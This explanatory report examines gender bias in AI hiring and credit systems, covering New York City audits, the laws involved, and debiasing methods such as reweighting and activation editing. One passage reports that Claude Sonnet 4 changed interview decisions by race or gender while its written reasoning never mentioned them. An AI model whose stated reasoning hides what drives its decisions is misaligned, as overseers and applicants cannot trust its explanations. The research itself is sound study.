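None of the 116 audits reported an impact ratio below 0.8 for women or men as a whole. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but these all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. This agrees with the pymetrics results. The audits are weaker evidence, though, because employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, and some audits include little information on how the employer uses its tool.

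Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, so a reader cannot tell whether opposite gaps in different jobs cancelled out. Several employers appeared to publish results from the same analysis of a shared tool. Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data instead of real applications. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which does not test the tool.

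Missing data are a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unidentified applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

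Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 450 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, and reports a ratio of 0.90 between their selection rates. Another 500 applicants are of unknown sex. If they were all women, the women's rate could be as low as 30% (450/1,500), which would give a ratio of 0.60, or as high as 63% (950/1,500), well above the men's 50%.

On this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits, counting all groups, could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The true figure depends on who declined to answer, and a woman who expects prejudice might be more likely to leave the question blank.

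### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline; 75% never reached the department, and one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer.

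According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources. Both write for DCI, a company that conducts such audits. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. A likely reason for the small number of complaints is that a rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she has little to base a complaint on.

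Enforcement may become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and automated decisions are among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Identical CVs, different scores

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's *Humanless Resources?* describes how staff created ten identical listings for a technologist job and ten candidates with the same CV, then submitted one candidate to each listing. They also submitted all ten candidates to a single listing, and repeated the tests for a legal officer job.

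Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also scored CVs written by ChatGPT above those written by people, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. The test shows that the scoring was unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the platforms favour men or women, because it did not vary gender. It also covered only two jobs.

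Unstable scores make gender bias harder to detect. Suppose a system scores women's CVs two points lower on average, but its score for any one CV varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. In a paired test, the woman's version would still score higher about 43% of the time. A tester would need about 250 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, about 16 pairs would be enough.

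Random variation in a system's decisions can also look like bias. As in the tests of medical advice, an auditor has to resubmit unchanged CVs to see how many decisions change by chance. A rejected applicant normally applies only once, so she can't tell whether her gender or chance lowered her score.

### Auditing an agent

An audit that tests one model with fixed inputs could miss much of what a recruiting agent does. A recruiter might rewrite the agent's instructions for each vacancy, and asking for a "natural leader" could affect women differently from asking for a "reliable organiser". The agent might also use notes about which candidates a manager liked before, which an audit would miss if it started with the agent's memory empty. The supplier can also change the model or search tool between annual audits.

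Audits also miss the people an agent never considers. Suppose a database contains 1,000 suitable women and 1,000 suitable men. An agent's search finds 100 of the women and 200 of the men, and it invites half of each group. The impact ratio among the people it assessed is 1.0, because it invites women and men at the same rate, but women in the database are half as likely as men to be invited.

Gerchick and colleagues cite research that makes a similar point about ordinary hiring software, which often works alongside other tools and human recruiters. To audit the whole process, an employer would need to keep records such as these:

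| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings for each vacancy | Whether a gap appeared after a change |
| Search terms, and everyone the search could have found | Whether the agent overlooked women before scoring anyone |
| Notes and memories the agent retrieved | Whether earlier judgements or personal details influenced a later step |
| Scores and the order of candidates at each step | Where the gap between women and men began or grew |
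| Changes by recruiters, interviews and job offers | Whether people narrowed or widened the gap |

The auditor would also need to know candidates' gender, preferably from a separate file that the agent can't read. Gender data may be hard to get. O'Sullivan told New York City that many vendors avoid collecting it because privacy laws require them to keep as little personal data as possible.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors might make similar choices for a single scoring model, but for an agent, both could say they had done a bias audit even if one tested only the final ranking and the other traced every step.

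### The law on automated hiring and credit

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk hiring and credit systems will apply from 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026. In employment, they cover targeted job advertisements, screening, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff. Developers will have to examine training data for possible bias and build systems that record events automatically. These logs could supply some of the records needed to audit an AI agent. Unlike New York's law, the Act does not require employers to publish selection rates for women and men.

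Executive Order 14281 turned US federal policy against disparate-impact liability in 2025, before the Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's vote in 2026. New York City's law still applies after these changes because it requires employers to publish the impact ratio but sets no threshold for it.

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) concludes that AI laws across the country remain few and narrow. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California applied its employment discrimination rules to automated tools in October 2025, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's requirements as increasingly complex.

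Other measures concern people who already have jobs. A California bill, SB 947, would forbid employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the bill was awaiting the governor's decision in late September, and that Connecticut now requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the courts are considering whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discrimination, or only the employers that use it. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software was biased,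 and the case does not concern gender. But if Mobley's theory succeeds, a woman rejected by many employers through the same software could have a claim against its maker.

A second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether an AI score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Mills explains. If it does, applicants could correct mistakes they now have no way of finding, because the Act lets people see and dispute the information in reports about them.

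## Which methods reduce gender bias, and where do they fail?

Developers can try to reduce gender bias by changing the information a system receives, its training, its instructions, its internal workings or how it turns scores into decisions. Several of these methods have narrowed gender gaps in tests, but some gaps returned when the task became more realistic, and some corrections created a new gap in the other direction.

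### Hiding names and gender

The simplest method removes names, titles and pronouns before the system reads an application, but removing only some of them has a limited effect. In experiments for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage. The models chose women 56.4% of the time when each file stated both name and gender. Deleting the gender line but keeping the name lowered this to 54.1%, only about a third of the way to an even split.

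Other clues remain even without names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. They then measured how well models could guess each candidate's gender. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, using a score that combines two kinds of accuracy and equals 1 for perfect guesses:

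| Details on the résumé | Score for guessing gender |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

The details also affected the results. When 18 models scored the résumés, the men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups, although the qualifications were identical. When models instead compared each version with a résumé without those details, men ranked higher among Chinese and white candidates, and women ranked higher among Indian and Malay candidates.

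Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so most real résumés would reveal less about gender. Some details could also be relevant to a job, as membership of a robotics club might be for an engineer. The main drawback of hiding more information is that an employer who deletes every clue to gender will also delete some evidence of ability.

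### Changing the training data or objective

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others when a model learns. One common formula gives each combination of gender and outcome this weight:

weight = (share of cases with that gender × share of cases with that outcome) ÷ share of cases with both

If the applicants in the earlier hiring example were the training data, reweighting would change their numbers as follows:

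| | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited women | 400 | 1.125 | 450 |
| Unsuited women | 600 | 0.917 | 550 |
| Suited men | 500 | 0.900 | 450 |
| Unsuited men | 500 | 1.100 | 550 |

In the weighted data, 45% of each gender are suited, so the model is less likely to penalise a word or career pattern just because it is more common among women. The original records alone are not enough to tell whether supervisors underrated women. If they did, the weights help, but if the records were accurate, the weights distort the data the model learns from.

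Such a correction can fail, as it did in Amsterdam, where a reweighted welfare model reduced one gap in tests but wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes a study of age discrimination in hiring in which equalising the groups' base rates created an "illusion of fairness". Developers should therefore test the corrected model on new data that has not been reweighted.

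A fairness constraint changes the goal of training instead of the data. The developer might add a penalty for any difference in selection rates, so that training balances accuracy against equality. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, equalising selection rates when base rates differ must move the model away from its most accurate decisions. In the hiring example, a perfect model would select 400 women and 500 men. Selecting 450 of each would mean hiring 50 unsuited women and rejecting 50 suited men, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 95%. If the records underrate women, though, some of the women counted as unsuited are in fact suited, and the true loss of accuracy is smaller.

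Webster cites results from a commercial hiring platform that trains its models with a fairness constraint. Across 60 models, 26 employers and about 400,000 candidates, women's selection rate was 0.98 times men's. The researchers had ties to the platform, and the ratio alone does not show how much the constraint contributed to the near-equal rates.

Further training can also make a language model less susceptible to irrelevant information. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that, in a recruitment task, training two models on artificial examples greatly increased their resistance to biases such as deference to authority. A warning in the prompt improved GPT-4o's resistance by 3.5 to 12 percentage points across several tasks. These tests did not cover gender. They also used different models for the two methods, so the results do not directly compare training with prompting.

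### Telling a language model to be fair

Giving a language model an instruction costs almost nothing and works with any model, even one whose inner workings the employer cannot change. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction in a Japanese setting. The researchers converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, matched each with two jobs, and put 12 men's and 12 women's names on it in turn. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

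Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and 0.14 points higher when the researchers told the models to ignore names and gender. The change could easily be due to chance. The preference for women became somewhat weaker in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but stronger in Llama 3.3. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might work better, but a neutral instruction also made almost no difference in the *PNAS* experiment on AI-written résumés.

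Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a filter to replace each name with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the gap. This was inevitable because the man's and woman's versions differed only in the name, so the filter made them identical. The result confirms that the names caused the gap, but it does not show that the filter would work on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the filtered applications, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety filter.

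Some prompts meant to reduce gender bias can make it worse. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés with different names or pronouns. In some tests, they told the models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. In others, they asked the models for reasons, or did both.

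None of these prompts reliably reduced bias. With one of them, Llama 2 13B became up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man. In the tests with pronouns, three of the seven models showed a significant gender difference in hiring with the ordinary prompt, and six did with the diversity statement.

This prompt may have had a larger effect than the Japanese one because of its wording. It referred to diversity, which a model could treat as a request to favour women, whereas the Japanese instruction was to disregard gender. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might respond differently. A threefold ratio can also come from a small difference, such as hiring 3% of women and 1% of men.

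Asking the models for reasons made them 15% to 26% less likely to hire anyone when the prompt had no diversity statement, and 34% to 40% less likely when it did. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between demographic groups, although the effect varied by model.

### Editing the model's internal representation of gender

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in this space, so activations for text about men lie further one way and those for text about women lie further the other.

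Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this to make models treat every candidate as neutral in gender and race. For gender, the method has four steps, which they repeat for each layer:

1. Give the model artificial cases about men and women, and average the activations for each gender.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the gender direction, u.
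3. Measure how far each gender's average lies along u, and find the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation, v, to that midpoint.

The last step uses this formula:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the gender direction. Suppose the men's average is at 6 and the women's at 2, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5, so both end up at 4. The edit leaves everything at right angles to the gender direction unchanged.

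Karvonen and Marks compared anti-bias prompts with and without this edit, using real résumés from IT workers. In a simple test, all four prompts seemed to work, as racial gaps in interview rates were below two percentage points in all four open models. When the researchers kept the same prompts but added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the gap in one model grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern in favour of women but were generally smaller.

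With the edit, the gaps were typically below one point and never above 2.5. The edit also reduced a racial gap that arose from college names, which suggests it can counteract some proxies that remain after candidates' names are removed.

Reading a model's explanations can miss bias that measuring its decisions reveals. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews 10% to 11% more often for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's race or gender reversed the decision, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

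The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, so an employer might have to adjust its hiring process to handle more or fewer candidates. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model such as GPT or Claude cannot apply it.

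*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed the internal direction that represents gender from language models that make recommendations. The models became less sensitive to gender internally, but their recommendations for men and women differed more. *CogBias* (2026) found that social biases were harder to locate inside models than other kinds of bias, such as errors of judgement, so a developer might edit the wrong direction and leave the bias in place.

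A model can also make fair decisions while carrying information that could make them unfair. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model whose approval decisions appeared unbiased by race. Adding the model's internal signal of race to 32 approved applications from people with typically white names could turn every approval into a denial. Nobody would do this in normal use, but the experiment shows that the information could influence decisions.

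Directions other than gender in a model's activations may also affect its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), moving activations along a direction associated with expertise changed how many candidates the models hired. There were no significant gaps between demographic groups in the hiring test. But if another model associated expertise with men, neutralising a separate gender direction might not fully remove the effect. The safest way to test any edit is to check that it changes decisions as intended.

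### Using different thresholds for men and women

An employer can leave the model unchanged and change how it uses the scores. In the earlier example with bell curves, where women's scores averaged two points below men's, a cut-off of 85 passes 15.9% of men and 11.5% of women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 83 would pass 15.9% of each group and raise the impact ratio from 0.73 to 1.

Whether a lower cut-off for women improves the decisions depends on why the scores differ. If the model scores women two points lower than equally good men, the lower cut-off corrects the error. If the scores are accurate, the employer will accept some women who are less suited to the job than men it rejects. In either case, a woman who scores 84 passes and a man with the same score does not.

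The closest evidence from real data comes from Kelley and colleagues' lending simulation. Using gender cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50%, but it changed the estimates of risk rather than the cut-off.

US law largely rules out setting different thresholds for men and women. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by sex on employment-related tests, and lenders may not use sex in a credit score. EU law allows some measures that help an under-represented sex. But in *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference only because employers still had to consider whether reasons specific to an individual man justified choosing him instead. A fixed lower threshold for women would be hard to defend under these rulings. Medicine is different, because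 a sex-specific threshold can make a diagnosis more accurate.

### Searching for a fairer model that is just as accurate

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. A developer can therefore train many versions with different features and settings, discard those that are not accurate enough, and choose the one with the smallest gender gap. In Straw and Wu's tests on liver disease, the most accurate model also had the smallest gender gap in missed cases, at 2.6 percentage points.

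This method has a legal advantage because the developer uses gender to compare models, not to make decisions about individuals. It still carries some risk in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that a city had discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. Choosing between models before anyone applies is different, because no applicant has yet earned a result. The search could also help people who bring a claim, since the Justice Department's 2026 opinion requires them to name an equally effective alternative that would narrow the gap.

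The main drawbacks are computing time and the risk of choosing a model that was just lucky. If a developer compares 100 models on data from a few hundred people, one may show almost no gap by chance, so the developer needs to check the chosen model on new data.

A model can also show a small gender gap because it assesses applicants poorly. A system that gives every applicant a score of 80 has a perfect impact ratio but is useless for choosing between them. When Webster audited eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. He recommends testing both fairness and competence.

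### What carries over to agents

Most of these methods correct a single model or decision, but an AI agent can reintroduce a gender gap at a later step. Developers could add four kinds of safeguard, some better tested than others.

Researchers have tested checks between steps, with mixed results. A reviewing agent helped only partly and briefly in Li and colleagues' experiments. In Wu and colleagues' system, a conventional prediction model cut the effect of one agent's biased instructions by 74% on average. A check seems more useful when it doesn't use the same kind of model as the step it checks.

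Having each AI agent record its judgement before a group discussion may reduce gender bias, but the evidence is only partial. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group will settle on a biased answer once its members' tendency to conform passes a certain threshold, even if their initial biases are modest. Recording judgements first should limit this. In one of the two forms of discussion that Madigan and colleagues tested, agents wrote a first draft alone, but the gender gap was not consistently smaller than in the other form. The agents then revised their drafts after reading one another's, so the experiment did not test averaging their independent answers.

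Ma and colleagues tested a safeguard for memory, in which a separate model labels biased material so that the agent can treat it as opinion instead of fact. The table shows how much the differences between groups' scores, averaged over gender and eight other characteristics, grew over 80 exchanges on a scale of 0 to 100 when DeepSeek-V3.1 made the decisions:

| Memory system | No safeguard | Small model adds labels | Large model adds labels |
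|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |

The large model roughly halved the growth, while the small one mostly didn't help. A fixed instruction to be fair often made the agent overcompensate in favour of disadvantaged groups, which also increased the differences.

This experiment did not test whether storing less information would help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a mistaken inference about a person can be treated as fact long afterward, and that requests for correction won't remove it because it was never in an official record. A developer could prevent some of this by storing only what the user actually said and deleting it when the task is finished.

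None of the agent experiments tested automatically stopping an agent when its outcomes for men and women diverge. Amsterdam set a precedent when it ended its welfare pilot, but people made that decision. An automatic stop would need careful design to avoid false alarms. If a system checked a fair agent's new decisions every week at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

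A stricter rule would take longer to detect a real problem. A single check needs about 390 applicants of each gender to detect the gap in the hiring example. Making each weekly check strict enough to keep the risk of a false alarm to about 5% over the whole year would raise that to about 850 of each. A small employer might never have that many applicants, and a large one could make hundreds of biased decisions before the agent stopped.

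### What should a correction aim for?

Even if a method worked perfectly, people would still disagree about what it should achieve. Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute describes two views. Supporters of individual fairness want identical cases treated identically. Supporters of group fairness think it is sometimes right to treat people differently to correct for unequal starting points.

The two sides can judge the same result differently. In Rozado's experiments, models chose women 56.4% of the time, though the men's files were equally good. Someone who wants identical treatment would call this discrimination, as they would if the models had preferred men. Some male candidates lost a promotion or a university place because of their gender, and nobody had openly decided that they should.

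Someone who wants to correct for disadvantage would look at the whole hiring process. Suppose a model passes women at 1.13 times men's rate, and prejudiced interviewers then hire them at 0.90 times men's rate. Women's overall hiring rate is then 1.02 times men's. Removing the model's bias in favor of women would lower that ratio to 0.90, so a supporter of group fairness might accept the bias until the interviews improve. One objection is that the men rejected by the model are not the people who benefit from the interviewers' prejudice, so one injustice does not make up for the other.

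Current models' preference for women is a poor form of correction even on the second view, because it does not target the jobs where women are under-represented. Women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan, but Hoffstedde and colleagues found a slightly stronger preference for women as secretaries than as finance managers. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested also recommended lower pay for women, even though they generally rated women as better qualified.

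Drage and Mackereth, cited by Webster, argue that developers cannot remove gender from a system as if it were a separate detail, because gender also shapes ideas about what a good candidate looks like. An employer that values long hours and an unbroken career could treat identical résumés identically and still use a standard that fits more men than women.

Some corrections should be acceptable to both sides. If career breaks do not predict how well people do a job, an employer can stop penalising anyone for taking one. This treats identical cases the same way and removes a disadvantage that falls more often on women. The disagreement is harder to resolve when a requirement does predict performance, but fewer women meet it because they had fewer opportunities earlier in life.
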